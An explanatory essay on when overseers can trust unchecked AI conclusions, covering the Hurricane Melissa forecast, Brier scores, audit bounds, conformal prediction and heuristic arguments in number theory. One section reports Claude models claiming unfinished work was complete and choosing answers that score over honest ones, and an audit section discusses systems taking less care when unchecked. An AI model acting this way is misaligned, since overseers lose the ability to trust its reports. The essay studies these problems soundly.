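# When to Trust AI Conclusions That Cannot Yet Be Checked

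## What it means to trust a conclusion before it can be checked

AI systems produce many answers that people have to use before anyone can check them, such as where a hurricane will come ashore, what shape a protein folds into, whether a mathematical conjecture is true, or how a company should make its next model safe. Deciding when to act on such answers draws on both statistics, which studies what we can learn from past results about future ones, and epistemology, which studies knowledge and justified belief. Here, the "overseer" is the person or institution that makes this decision and answers for the result.

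On the morning of October 25, 2025, Philippe Papin, a forecaster at the US National Hurricane Center, had to decide whether to trust an AI forecast of Tropical Storm Melissa. The storm was moving toward Jamaica at about one knot, with winds of 70 mph. Google DeepMind's weather model had simulated the storm fifty times, and in roughly forty of those simulations Melissa became a Category 5 hurricane, the highest category. Papin reported the count in the center's *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 17* (2025) but declined to follow it, writing "I am not ready to forecast that intensity yet" and giving the uncertain track as the reason. The official forecast peaked at 155 mph, just short of Category 5. In the same bulletin, he told Jamaicans to complete all preparations that day.

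No observation available that morning could settle the matter, and landfall was about three days off. Papin had evidence on both sides. The DeepMind model had been among the center's best guides that season to both the paths and the strength of storms, and Melissa was moving slowly over water of 30–31°C. But this was the center's first season using AI models in live forecasting, as Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin noted in *2025 NHC Verification Report Preview* (2025). Earlier in the same storm, the model's average track had jumped abruptly from the northeast side of the range of forecasts to the southwest, according to another National Hurricane Center discussion. The model was also unfamiliar. Forecasters are used to seeing data on wind, pressure, humidity and sea surface temperature, and how physics-based models interpret them, the Florida public broadcaster WUSF (2025) reported.

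Melissa made landfall in southwestern Jamaica on October 28 with winds of 185 mph, well into Category 5, as Kelly reported in *Hurricane Melissa Tropical Cyclone Update* (2025). Preliminary NOAA figures put the toll in Jamaica at 45 deaths and $8.8 billion in damage. According to Cangialosi and colleagues, the National Hurricane Center gave almost three days' notice of a Category 5 landfall, so Papin's hesitation lasted less than a day. That hesitation is less clearly a mistake than the outcome makes it look.

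### When the check comes, if it comes

Landfall was the verification of Melissa's forecast. Verification means a check that settles whether a conclusion is true: a proof, an experiment, or the arrival of the date a forecast was about. The difficulty of the overseer's problem depends a good deal on when that check is due and how much effort or money it takes.

An overseer can check a forecast by waiting for the outcome, but has to decide what to do in the meantime. Each forecast that resolves adds to the evidence about how far to trust the next one.

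Laboratories can already check a predicted protein structure by experiment, but the experiment is slow or expensive, so they have to choose which predictions to test. Because the check exists, a laboratory can run an audit, which means fully verifying a sample of answers to estimate the error rate of the rest. If it tests 100 predictions picked at random from 10,000 and finds five wrong, its best single guess for the error rate of the untested ones is about 5%.

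There may be no agreed way to check strategic or philosophical advice. The essay *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes tasks where human experts often disagree, software cannot grade the result, and checking an answer may be little easier than producing one. Advice on making AI safe is often like this. Waiting doesn't reliably help, because experts may still disagree two years later about whether a research agenda was any good.

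Real questions do not always fit into one of these categories. A strategy memo usually contains some forecasts that can be checked within six months, but its overall judgment may never be tested. For anyone who has to act on it now, a forecast about the year 2100 is about as uncheckable as a philosophical claim.

Until a conclusion can be checked, the overseer usually has a heuristic argument, which is reasoning that makes a claim likely without proving it and that new information can overturn. In the bulletin, for example, Papin argued that the storm was likely to strengthen rapidly because it had lined up vertically, seemed to be escaping the winds that had been shearing it, and was over very warm water. An early turn over Jamaica's mountains would have overturned this argument without showing that any step of it was unreasonable.

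### Track records, calibration and the Brier score

An overseer may also have a track record of past answers that have since been checked and found right or wrong. By the time Hurricane Melissa formed, forecasters had spent months validating the DeepMind model, according to Google DeepMind's *How WeatherNext helped the National Hurricane Center* (2026).

People need to interpret track records carefully, even their own. Cangialosi and colleagues count 2025 among the center's most skillful years for forecasting storm strength, even though its average errors were larger than in the previous couple of years. They measured skill against a simple statistical baseline, which showed that the year's storms were about 50% harder to predict than average. Another difficulty is distribution shift, a difference between the cases on which someone tested a system and the cases on which they use it. Before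 Melissa, the center had never forecast Category 5 for a hurricane that was still at Category 1, so its success with other storms that season was evidence from cases not quite like this one.

A track record can also show whether a system is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that prove right. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives an 80% chance on a hundred occasions, the event happens on about eighty of them. When forty of the fifty simulations in an ensemble show an event, that amounts to an 80% chance only if the ensemble is calibrated.

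Even people who know their subject can be badly miscalibrated. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) tabulated 85 rain forecasts from the period when the US Weather Bureau was experimenting with probabilities. When the stated chance of rain was 80% or more, it rained half the time. The forecasts were still informative, since rain was far rarer when the stated chance was low, and Brier suggested that the forecaster adjust the scale.

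To grade such forecasts Brier proposed the measure that now bears his name. In its usual modern form, the Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, averaged over all the questions. Lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. (Brier's own version adds the squared errors for the event and for its absence, so it gives 0.08 and 1.28, on a scale from 0 to 2.)

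The score has a property that matters for trust. Suppose an event has a true probability *p* and the forecaster states *q*. The expected score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The second term does not depend on what the forecaster states, and the first is smallest when *q* equals *p*. So forecasters do best by stating their real estimate. If the true chance is 0.8, stating 0.8 gives an expected score of 0.16, while stating 1 gives 0.20 and stating 0.5 gives 0.25.

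Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. In an example of Brier's, it rained on three occasions out of ten. Someone who forecast a 0.3 chance of rain every time would have been perfectly calibrated, but wouldn't have helped anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. On the modern scale, where lower is better, those constant forecasts score 0.21, while the forecasts in Brier's example, which mostly separated the wet occasions from the dry ones, score about 0.095.

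Hurricane Melissa adds one forecast to the DeepMind model's record, but accounts of the model's confidence differ. Google DeepMind reports 80% confidence in a Category 5 landfall in Jamaica five days ahead, rising to nearly 100% three days ahead. Papin, writing about three days ahead, still counted roughly forty runs in fifty, or 80%. The two figures may refer to different runs or slightly different events. The discrepancy is small, but a record is easier to rely on when someone other than the developer wrote the numbers down before the outcome was known.

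### Honest error and answers shaped to please

Brier worried that a forecaster who knows the scoring rule might find it easier to work out which forecast will score well than to work out the weather, and might then predict something other than what he or she expects. His paper calls this "playing the system." The squared score removes the temptation, but only because the forecast can eventually be compared with the actual weather. Where no outcome ever arrives, the grade has to be someone's impression of the answer, and a system trained on such grades can raise them by giving answers that look better to the grader.

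An honest error occurs when a system's answer is still aimed at the question but is wrong because the data was misleading or the problem was too hard. A strategic error comes from an answer shaped to please or mislead whoever is checking, which training can produce as a habit, without any plan. Redwood Research reports a good deal of behavior that looks like this in Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, two Anthropic models that newer ones have since replaced. On large, hard-to-check tasks, the models would skip the trickier parts, say the work was complete, and barely mention the gaps, if at all. When asked directly whether they had followed all the instructions, they typically admitted that they had not. AI reviewers helped only somewhat, partly because the runs that cheated looked better even though they accomplished less. Redwood calls the tendency "apparent-success-seeking" and attributes it mainly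 to poor grading of hard-to-check work during training. It does not allege deliberate sabotage.

That is one practitioner's experience with unusually demanding uses. The essay put the chance that these behaviors would be greatly reduced within a year at about 70%, but described similar problems as very likely to persist in tasks that are very difficult to check.

A system card (a developer's published report on a model's tests) for Claude Mythos 5.2, a newer model, calls it "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" because in a biology exercise it overrated how new some minor variations on existing work were (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). This could easily be honest error. *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) describes a case that is harder to explain that way. In a training exercise, Claude Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with stricter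 safeguards, recognized that a published answer was wrong, suspected that the answer key would reward it anyway, and reasoned that training would penalize the honest answer relative to the expected one. The essay also says that Fable 5.2 sometimes chooses the answer that scores.

The distinction matters to an overseer because honest mistakes occur whether or not anyone will check, while answers shaped for a checker go wrong mostly where the checker is weak. A system that gives such answers can have an excellent record on the answers people verified and a much worse one on the rest.

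### Believing, acting and deferring

Papin's bulletin urged people to prepare while withholding belief in part of what the model predicted. This was consistent, because people had to prepare whether or not the model was right on the point Papin doubted. A later National Hurricane Center discussion noted "no practical difference" between a Category 4 and a Category 5 landfall in Jamaica, since both would bring catastrophic wind damage.

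An overseer may also be right to believe an answer but wrong to act on it. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that a medical AI system's reliability can justify believing its results even when nobody can see how it reached them, but that ethical concerns remain even when the results are trustworthy. A summary in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* suggests that acting on a result may require stronger evidence than believing it, and that reliability is only one of the things that make a system fit to act on.

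Deference means acting on an AI system's judgment without being able to assess it independently. Papin, who had physical reasons and other models to weigh alongside DeepMind's, was not quite deferring. A family in Kingston boarding up its windows was much closer to doing so. Deference can cover one task or nearly everything. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* considers the extreme case, in which AI systems do virtually all the work of building their successors, managing outside risks and making strategic decisions.

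Philosophers disagree about how much weight people should give their own judgment when they defer to an authority. Preemptionism holds that if an authority is reliably better than you are, its verdict should replace your own reasons, because mixing the two can only reduce accuracy. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) rejects this view for AI. An opaque system gives few signs of when it is failing, and its general success may lead users to assume that it has already taken into account whatever they know. Lange argues that users should treat the output as a strong reason among others. They would defer by default, but hold back if the question lies outside the system's validated domain, if the system shows bias or recurring errors, if a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or if they have evidence that the system plausibly did not consider. Papin's forecast seems to fit this approach.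 It was closer to the DeepMind average for intensity than to any other guidance, but stopped short of the model's most dramatic prediction while the track was in doubt.

Looking for signs of reliability doesn't help if the signs are misleading. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) distinguishes between people who defer because it is easiest, people who defer on good evidence, and people who study the signs carefully but are fooled by them. It treats the last case as especially damaging, presumably because the user's diligence offers no protection.

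### The main answers

There are five main answers to the question of when an overseer may trust a conclusion that nobody has yet checked.

- Wait for proof, and act on nothing that verification has not settled.
- Rely on the track record, since a system that has usually been right on similar questions deserves belief on the next one, however it works inside.
- Require reasons that a person can inspect, and treat an unexplained verdict as no more than a suggestion.
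- Let the stakes decide, asking for more evidence as the cost of a wrong action grows and for less as the cost of delay does.
- Refuse wherever training may have taught the system to look right.

Supporters of track records have argued most with supporters of inspectable reasons. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) defend what they call computational reliabilism, the view that results deserve trust when a reliable process produces them. They focus on computer simulations and name four sources of support: verification and validation, robustness tests, a history of successful and failed uses, and expert knowledge. *Beyond transparency* (2025) applies the view to algorithms in general and challenges the other side with the example of an algorithm that classifies suspects as criminals from their faces. The paper argues that transparency about the algorithm's workings would justify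 believing its verdicts, whereas evidence from outside the algorithm would indicate that it is unreliable. A supporter of inspectable reasons would probably reply that people find out an algorithm's reasons are bad by inspecting them.

Human judgment can be part of the reliable process. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) treats complementarity, roughly the ability of a person and an AI system to do better together than either does alone, as another indicator of reliability. Melissa may be an example, since the center's own intensity forecasts, made with access to the models' output, beat every individual model at nearly every time range.

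Visible reasons can mislead when the system that gives the answer also writes them. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues that a chatbot's displayed reasoning can make it seem more humanlike and authoritative, and so encourage people to rely on the text when they should be verifying the facts. An overseer who only reads the reasons may become more confident without being better informed.

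Strict refusal would exclude most chatbot output, because chatbot training nearly always includes somebody's judgment of how good an answer looks. It would exclude much less from other AI systems. The DeepMind hurricane model, for example, learned from decades of recorded weather, so an overseer who held this view could have used its forecast for Melissa and still rejected a language model's advice on how to make AI safe.

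## What a record of checked answers can guarantee about the next one

A laboratory that finds five errors in a random sample of 100 predicted protein structures may have drawn a lucky sample. A standard calculation lets it say, with 95% confidence, only that the error rate is below about 10%. Such calculations are a large part of the appeal of relying on a track record, because they express the record as a number and show which assumptions that number depends on.

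### The rule of three

The arithmetic is simplest when an audit finds no errors at all. Suppose the true error rate is *p* and the overseer checks *n* answers picked at random. Each one is right with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them are right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The overseer then looks for the error rate at which a clean audit would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

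*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives this exact limit for small medical trials. Taking logarithms gives an approximation that people can work out in their heads. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*, which is called the rule of three. After 300 checks with no errors, the overseer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 checks with no errors.

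In the 1990s, some surgeons were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or even no complications. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged them to keep the rule of three in mind. A surgeon with 30 operations and no complications can rule out only complication rates above about 10%.

The 95% describes the method. If the true error rate were 1% or more, 300 checks would all come back clean at most about one time in twenty. This does not mean that the next answer has a 1% chance of being wrong. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) warns that using these cautious upper limits in further predictions or decisions can backfire, and recommends using all the available information to estimate the rate itself. For instance, someone who began by thinking every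 error rate equally likely would, after 300 clean checks, estimate a 1 in 302 chance, or about 0.3%, that the next answer is wrong. That is about a third of the upper limit, but it depends on a starting assumption that the rule of three does not need.

The check also has to catch errors reliably. When a trial reports no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. If a check catches only half of the errors, 300 clean results put the upper limit on the error rate at about 2%.

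### Four ways the bound fails

The derivation assumes a random sample, but people tend to check whatever is easiest to check. Suppose 90% of a system's answers are easy to check and all correct, while the other 10% are hard to check and half of them are wrong. An overseer who checks 300 of the easy answers will find no errors and conclude that the error rate is below 1%, when it is 5%. A random sample of 300 from all the answers would contain no errors only about once in five million tries.

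Even a properly random sample of checked answers represents only the pool it came from. Three hundred correct answers about contract law put no limit on the error rate for tax law. People have to find out by experiment whether reliability carries over from one kind of question to another, especially a harder kind.

Correlated errors are a problem when the overseer uses the audit to predict future answers. They do no harm within a fixed pool, because a random draw is equally likely to land on any wrong answer, however the wrong answers cluster. Future answers are harder to predict because copies of one model share its blind spots. If 300 audited answers came from just ten types of question, and the copies got each type either wholly right or wholly wrong, the overseer would have made only ten independent checks, and the limit would be about 26%.

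Checking whether different models agree helps less than one might hope. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested language models on multiple-choice legal questions. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. Better models may not fix this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to make the same mistakes.

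Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, found the same problem when asking four models which rules a simple piece of code could check and which needed judgment. When all four called a rule checkable, they were right 97–99% of the time on regulations and synthetic examples, but only 83% of the time on the rules of a working AI agent, where they tended to make the same mistake. These figures are approximate because an AI model supplied the reference labels for the real rules. Rhodes also tried confirming the models' verdicts with another AI judge. Agreement with the judge rose from 30% to 77% across groups of rules, but the share of rules that really were checkable stayed the same, so the judge seems to have missed the same errors as the models.

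The bound also fails if the system can tell which answers someone will check and takes less care with the rest. A bigger audit will then only measure the careful behavior more precisely. One defense is to collect all the answers before drawing the sample, so the system cannot treat the checked ones differently. The system must also be unable to alter the evidence, and Rhodes accepts an automatic check on an agent only if the check reads records that the agent cannot write. Neither precaution helps with questions that nobody can verify, because they can never be in the sample.

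### Conformal prediction and exchangeability

An audit estimates an error rate for a whole pool. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed in the 1990s, gives a guarantee about the next case. It replaces the single answer with a set of candidate answers, and the set contains the correct answer at a rate the user chooses, such as 90%. Statisticians call this rate coverage.

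Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain the method with a program that identifies what is in a photograph by giving each possible label a probability. With 500 photographs and a target of 90%, it works like this:

1. Take 500 photographs that the program did not see in training and whose correct labels people already know.
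2. Score each one as 1 minus the probability that the program gave to the correct label. A high score means the program was badly wrong.
3. Sort the scores and take the 451st smallest as the cutoff (451 is 90% of 501, rounded up).
4. For a new photograph, list every label that would score at or below the cutoff. If the cutoff is 0.85, the list includes every label with a probability of at least 15%.

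The correct label of the new photograph also has a score, though nobody knows it yet. If the new photograph was drawn in the same way as the other 500, that score is equally likely to fall in any of the 501 places in the ranking, so the chance that it falls in the lowest 451 places is 451/501, or just over 90%.

The argument holds even if the program is bad, but the lists then get long, and a list of nearly every animal in the zoo is valid but useless. The 90% is an average over possible sets of test photographs. Angelopoulos and Bates calculate that with a set of 1,000 photographs, the real coverage will typically be between 88% and 92%.

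The argument requires exchangeability, which is a weaker condition than independence. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) explains that cases are exchangeable if every ordering of them is equally probable. Cards drawn from a shuffled deck are exchangeable but not independent, because drawing one ace makes the next ace less likely. Weather records usually are not exchangeable, because this week resembles last week more than it resembles last summer.

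If the overseer knows exactly how the new cases differ from the checked ones, they can correct for the difference by reweighting the checked ones. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a system that reads MRI scans. Half of its test scans came from infants and half from adults, but in the hospital only 5% come from infants. Weighting each infant test scan by 0.1 and each adult one by 1.9 restores the guarantee, if the relation between scans and diseases is the same in the test set and the hospital. For gradual change over time, the overseer can give recent cases more weight, but the size of any remaining gap in coverage depends on how fast the cases are changing, which nobody knows exactly.

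Unknown shifts are worse. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested small language models that choose from a fixed list of options, as a program for routing customer messages might. They set a target error rate of 10% and then changed the subject matter, the mix of cases or the options. One method let the model answer only when its conformal set contained a single option, and it exceeded the target in 9 to 14 of 27 tests. This was a slightly unfair test of conformal prediction, whose guarantee covers all the sets together, not the single-option ones alone. A method designed to control errors among the answers given still exceeded the target in 3 to 5 tests. Saeed and colleagues write that no such guarantee is possible for shifts a system has not seen before.

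### Answering only when confident

The method that did better in those tests is a form of selective answering, in which a system answers only when its confidence is above some threshold. The share of questions it answers is called its coverage, a second meaning of that term, and the share of those answers that are wrong is its risk. Raising the threshold usually lowers both coverage and risk.

The share of questions a model answers and its accuracy on those questions don't mean much separately. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right with one that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first answers about 5% of all questions correctly and 0.05% incorrectly, while the second answers 72% correctly and 8% incorrectly. These figures don't show which model is better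 at choosing when to abstain, because the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

An overseer can set a threshold with the same logic as the audit. Angelopoulos and Bates start from the strictest threshold, compute an upper limit on the error rate among the checked answers that pass it, and relax the threshold until that limit would exceed the target. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) sets thresholds for language models in a similar way. By the rule of three, certifying a 1% error rate takes roughly 300 checked answers above the threshold, even if all of them are right. If the system rarely gives high-confidence answers, collecting that many will take a long time.

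Much depends on how well the confidence signal predicts whether an answer is correct. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) had models check their own answers and used the result as a measure of confidence. On a set of science questions, this let one model answer 46% of the questions at a 10% error rate, up from under 1% with a simpler signal. On questions that invite common misconceptions, the same model gained much less, and another simple signal did better than self-checking.

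Developers can also train a model to abstain by itself. Zhang and colleagues found that one such method beat a confidence threshold applied to the original model, but mainly because the training had improved the model's answers. The method was no better at selecting which answers to withhold than a threshold with a good confidence signal. A model trained purely for accuracy, with a threshold added afterwards, made slightly fewer errors on average than the abstention-trained model at the same answer rate. This is convenient for an overseer, who can adjust a threshold when the stakes change, whereas training largely fixes how often a model abstains.

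### Why an average says little about one costly case

The guarantees so far hold on average, so a system can meet them while always failing for one group of cases. In an example from Angelopoulos and Bates, 90% of people belong to group A and 10% to group B. The prediction sets always contain the truth for group A and never for group B, so their overall coverage is exactly 90%, as the guarantee requires.

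An overseer who knows which groups matter can calibrate separately for each one, but this takes data from every group. If one answer in a thousand is a dangerous case, an overseer who audits at random has to check about 300,000 answers to find 300 dangerous ones. If someone can recognize the dangerous cases in advance, sampling only from those takes far fewer checks.

A guarantee for the particular case at hand would be better still. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026) gives a new proof that no useful guarantee of this kind exists without further assumptions. Some cases, such as one storm on one morning, will never recur exactly. The past data contains no other example of such a case, so the data would look the same whether the case follows the usual pattern or does something completely different. A method that has to be right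 90% of the time in either situation must allow for anything. The paper shows that the sets of outcomes it predicts must be, on average, at least as large as those of a method that ignores the data and lists every possible outcome 90% of the time and none the other 10%.

People usually argue about the further assumptions. A forecaster who thinks warm water strengthens storms in much the same way everywhere can learn about Hurricane Melissa from other hurricanes. That belief may be well founded, but it comes from physics, not from the count of past successes. How much certainty an overseer needs also depends on how much harm a mistake would do, which an error rate doesn't measure.

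### A theorem about systems that never err

Suppose an overseer gives up on error rates and asks for a system that is never wrong, allowing it to abstain as often as it likes. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, a paper in the proceedings of the 2026 Symposium on Foundations of Responsible Computing (FORC), prove that such a system comes with a limitation of its own. They use three definitions:

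- A system is *accurate* if it never makes a false claim. It may always abstain. In some settings this is close to what people mean by safety.
- A group of people *trust* a system if they assume that it is accurate, whatever their reasons.
- A system has *human-level reasoning* if, whenever a person has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has at least some chance of solving it too.

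The theorem is that no system can be all three at once.

The proof borrows from two earlier results. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any sufficiently expressive formal system contains true statements that it cannot prove. A few years later, Alan Turing showed that no procedure can determine, for every computer program, whether it will eventually stop. In the simplest version of Panigrahy and Sharan's argument, an AI system called A judges whether programs stop. Someone writes a program G that queries A about whether G itself will stop. If A answers that G stops, G runs forever. If A gives any other answer, G stops at once.

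If A said that G stops, G would run forever and A's claim would be false. An accurate A therefore never says that G stops, so G always receives some other answer and stops. This argument lets someone else prove that G stops, although A can never say so, but only by assuming that A is accurate.

Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to planning problems and to checking whether a program ever enters a harmful state. The result also does not depend on infinite running times. For any time limit, there is a program that A cannot classify without using nearly all of that time, although someone who trusts A can classify it with a short proof. Another version covers systems that state probabilities. If A always finishes and its probabilities are accurate to within 25 percentage points, some program provably stops with probability at least 0.99, but A always abstains on it.

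These results have limited practical use, mostly because their definitions are so strict. A system that makes one mistake in a billion answers is not accurate in this sense, so the main theorem does not apply to it. No audit could establish such accuracy, since even an audit that finds no errors leaves an upper limit of 3/*n* on the error rate. Trust is defined just as strictly. An overseer who is 99% sure that A is accurate ends up about 99% sure that G stops, which is a good reason to believe that G stops but not a proof.

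The problems in the proof are also peculiar, because each one refers to the system trying to solve it. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems, though they speculate that general-purpose systems may come across questions about themselves. Retraining A to handle G doesn't remove the limit, because someone can write a new G for the new system.

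A second AI system that assumed A was accurate could presumably give the same proof about G, so the theorem doesn't show that people reason better than machines, and Panigrahy and Sharan don't claim that it does. The loss to an overseer looks small, because an accurate system abstains on these questions and so misleads nobody, and whoever trusts it can work out the answer in a few lines.

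## How heuristic arguments support a claim without proving it

Mathematicians are confident of many unproved statements, partly because of past successes and often also because they have a heuristic argument. Heuristic arguments in mathematics tend to follow one pattern. Mazur, in *Heuristics*, describes it as using everything relevant that people know about a question, then assuming that "everything else relevant to the problem in question is random." The usual example is the twin primes.

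### Counting twin primes

Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. The twin prime conjecture, which is still unproven, states that there are infinitely many. In 2026 the OpenAI researcher Weijie Su used AI to prove that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 186, but he told 韩 (2026) in the interview *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读* that a proof for a difference of 2 was still far off. Mathematicians can still estimate very accurately how many twin primes there are below any large number.

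A heuristic estimate of the number of twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, starts from the prime number theorem, which has been proved. Near a large number *n*, about one number in log *n* is prime, where log is the natural logarithm. Near 100 million, that is about one in 18. A model that Harald Cramér proposed in 1936 treats each number as if chance alone decided whether it is prime, with probability 1/log *n*. In this model, *n* and *n* + 2 are both prime with probability 1/(log *n*)². Adding these probabilities for every *n* up to 100 million gives about 333,530 pairs.

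That is too low, because *n* and *n* + 2 are related. If *n* is a prime above 2, then *n* + 2 is odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. The estimate needs a correction of this kind for every small divisor:

- **Divisor 2.** Two unrelated numbers are both odd a quarter of the time, but *n* and *n* + 2 are both odd half the time. Multiply by 2.
- **Divisor 3.** Two unrelated numbers both escape divisibility by 3 with probability (2/3)² = 4/9. For *n* and *n* + 2 both to escape it, *n* must leave remainder 2, which happens a third of the time. Multiply by 3/4.
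- **Any larger prime *p*.** The two probabilities are (1 − 1/*p*)² and 1 − 2/*p*, and their ratio is 1 − 1/(*p* − 1)². That is 15/16 for 5 and 35/36 for 7.

The corrections multiply together, because a number's remainder on division by one prime has no bearing on its remainder for another. The product 2 × 3/4 × 15/16 × 35/36 × … settles at about 1.3203. This gives the estimate that G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood published in 1923:

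twin prime pairs up to *N* ≈ 1.3203 × ∫₂ᴺ d*t*/(log *t*)².

PrimePages' *Twin Primes* compares this estimate with actual counts. The second column below leaves out the factor of 1.3203 to show how much it changes the estimate.

| Up to | Independence alone | Hardy–Littlewood | Actual count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 6,247 | 8,248 | 8,169 |
| 10⁸ | 333,530 | 440,368 | 440,312 |
| 10¹⁰ | 20,761,135 | 27,411,417 | 27,412,679 |

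The largest count in OEIS's *Number of twin prime pairs below 10^n* is 808,675,888,577,436 pairs below 10¹⁸. The formula's estimate is about 13 million too high, an error of less than two parts in 100 million. The constant 1.3203 came from the reasoning about divisors and wasn't chosen to fit these counts, so the agreement is a real test of that reasoning.

Mathematicians already use the Hardy–Littlewood formula in other calculations. Thomas Nicely's *Enumeration to 1e14 of the twin primes and Brun's constant* concerns the sum of the reciprocals of the twin primes. This sum is finite, but adding up its terms approaches it extremely slowly. Assuming the formula is right gives a good estimate of what the remaining terms add up to, and so a much better value for the whole sum, but that value would be wrong if the formula were wrong.

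A different kind of evidence comes from finite fields, which are number systems with finitely many elements. Will Sawin and Mark Shusterman proved a version of the twin prime conjecture for these systems. Shusterman called this a big new piece of evidence for the original conjecture, according to *Mathematicians Solve 'Twin Prime Conjecture'*, although the method probably won't carry over.

### The presumption of independence

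Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, argue that one default assumption underlies a great many arguments like this. They wrote the paper at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that works on the theory of making AI safe. Write E[*X*] for the expected value of a quantity *X*. If you have estimates for *X* and *Y* but know nothing about how they are related, then assume

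E[*XY*] = E[*X*] E[*Y*]

until someone points out a correlation. For events, this means multiplying their probabilities.

Divisibility gives a simple example of how the independence assumption can fail and how to repair it. A quarter of whole numbers are divisible by 4 and a sixth are divisible by 6, so if the two properties were independent, 1/24 of whole numbers would be divisible by both. The true figure is 1/12, because the numbers divisible by both are the multiples of 12. The two properties are correlated because each requires the number to be even. Half of all whole numbers are even, and among those, half are divisible by 4 and a third by 6. Assuming independence only among the even numbers therefore gives the correct figure, 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/12. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted by Christiano and colleagues, gives the general rule of treating events as independent given the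 obvious cause of their correlation, once that cause has been found.

The method also gives answers where no check is feasible. SHA-256 is a standard function that scrambles data into a string of 256 bits. There are 2²⁵⁶ possible 256-bit inputs, far too many to test whether any produces a string of all zeros. If each has an independent 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of doing so, the probability that at least one does is about 1 − 1/*e*, or 63%.

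Christiano and colleagues distinguish two kinds of uncertainty in such estimates. The first is chance. A mathematician who assumes only independence would expect about one pair of twin primes between 10,000 and 10,100. There are four, which is a little surprising but no reason to doubt the method. The second is defeasibility, the possibility that someone notices a correlation that changes the estimate completely. The same assumption predicts infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1, with a probability of 1 that accounts only for chance. The only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two neighboring numbers is even.

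Most importantly, an overseer has to discount a number from a heuristic argument because the argument may have missed a correlation. The argument itself provides no figure for that discount.

Missed correlations can be much harder to spot than evenness. Fermat's equation, *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ, is an example. For a given *a*, there are *a* sums with *b* no larger than *a*, and they all lie between *a*ⁿ and 2*a*ⁿ. The number of *n*th powers in that range is also proportional to *a*. If both sets fell at random among the *a*ⁿ numbers there, the expected number of matches would be proportional to *a* × *a*/*a*ⁿ, or 1/*a*ⁿ⁻². For *n* = 4 and above, the sum of these terms over all *a* is small, so a solution is unlikely. For *n* = 3, the terms are proportional to 1/*a* and their sum grows without limit, so by this argument two cubes somewhere add up to a third with probability 1.

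The equation has no solutions. A search up to a million should have found about three, and the chance of finding none was about 5%, which is suspicious but not decisive. However, an algebraic formula turns any solution into a larger one, and careful analysis shows that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one through this formula. So if there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the estimated probability that a solution exists falls from 1 to 0.

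Smaller corrections can also move an estimate away from the truth. For *n* = 4, Christiano and colleagues begin with a 2.8% chance of a solution. Checking the case *a* = 6 lowers it to 2.3%, and ruling out multiples of smaller solutions lowers it to 1.4%. Accounting for how the powers cluster then raises it to 1.7%, and considering remainders after division by 5 raises it to 2.2%. There is no solution, so the last two corrections made the estimate worse even though both were valid. Checking more small cases helps much more here, and soon raises the confidence that there is no solution to 99.99%.

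### Which conjectures have a heuristic argument

To see how widely the method applies, Christiano and colleagues took a random sample of the 105 pages in Wikipedia's category of unsolved problems in number theory. They estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. About 30% follow from the random model of the primes, including Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Another 6% or so follow from counting arguments like the one for Fermat's equation. Many of the rest need their own argument. They guess that an expert in number theory could get above 90%.

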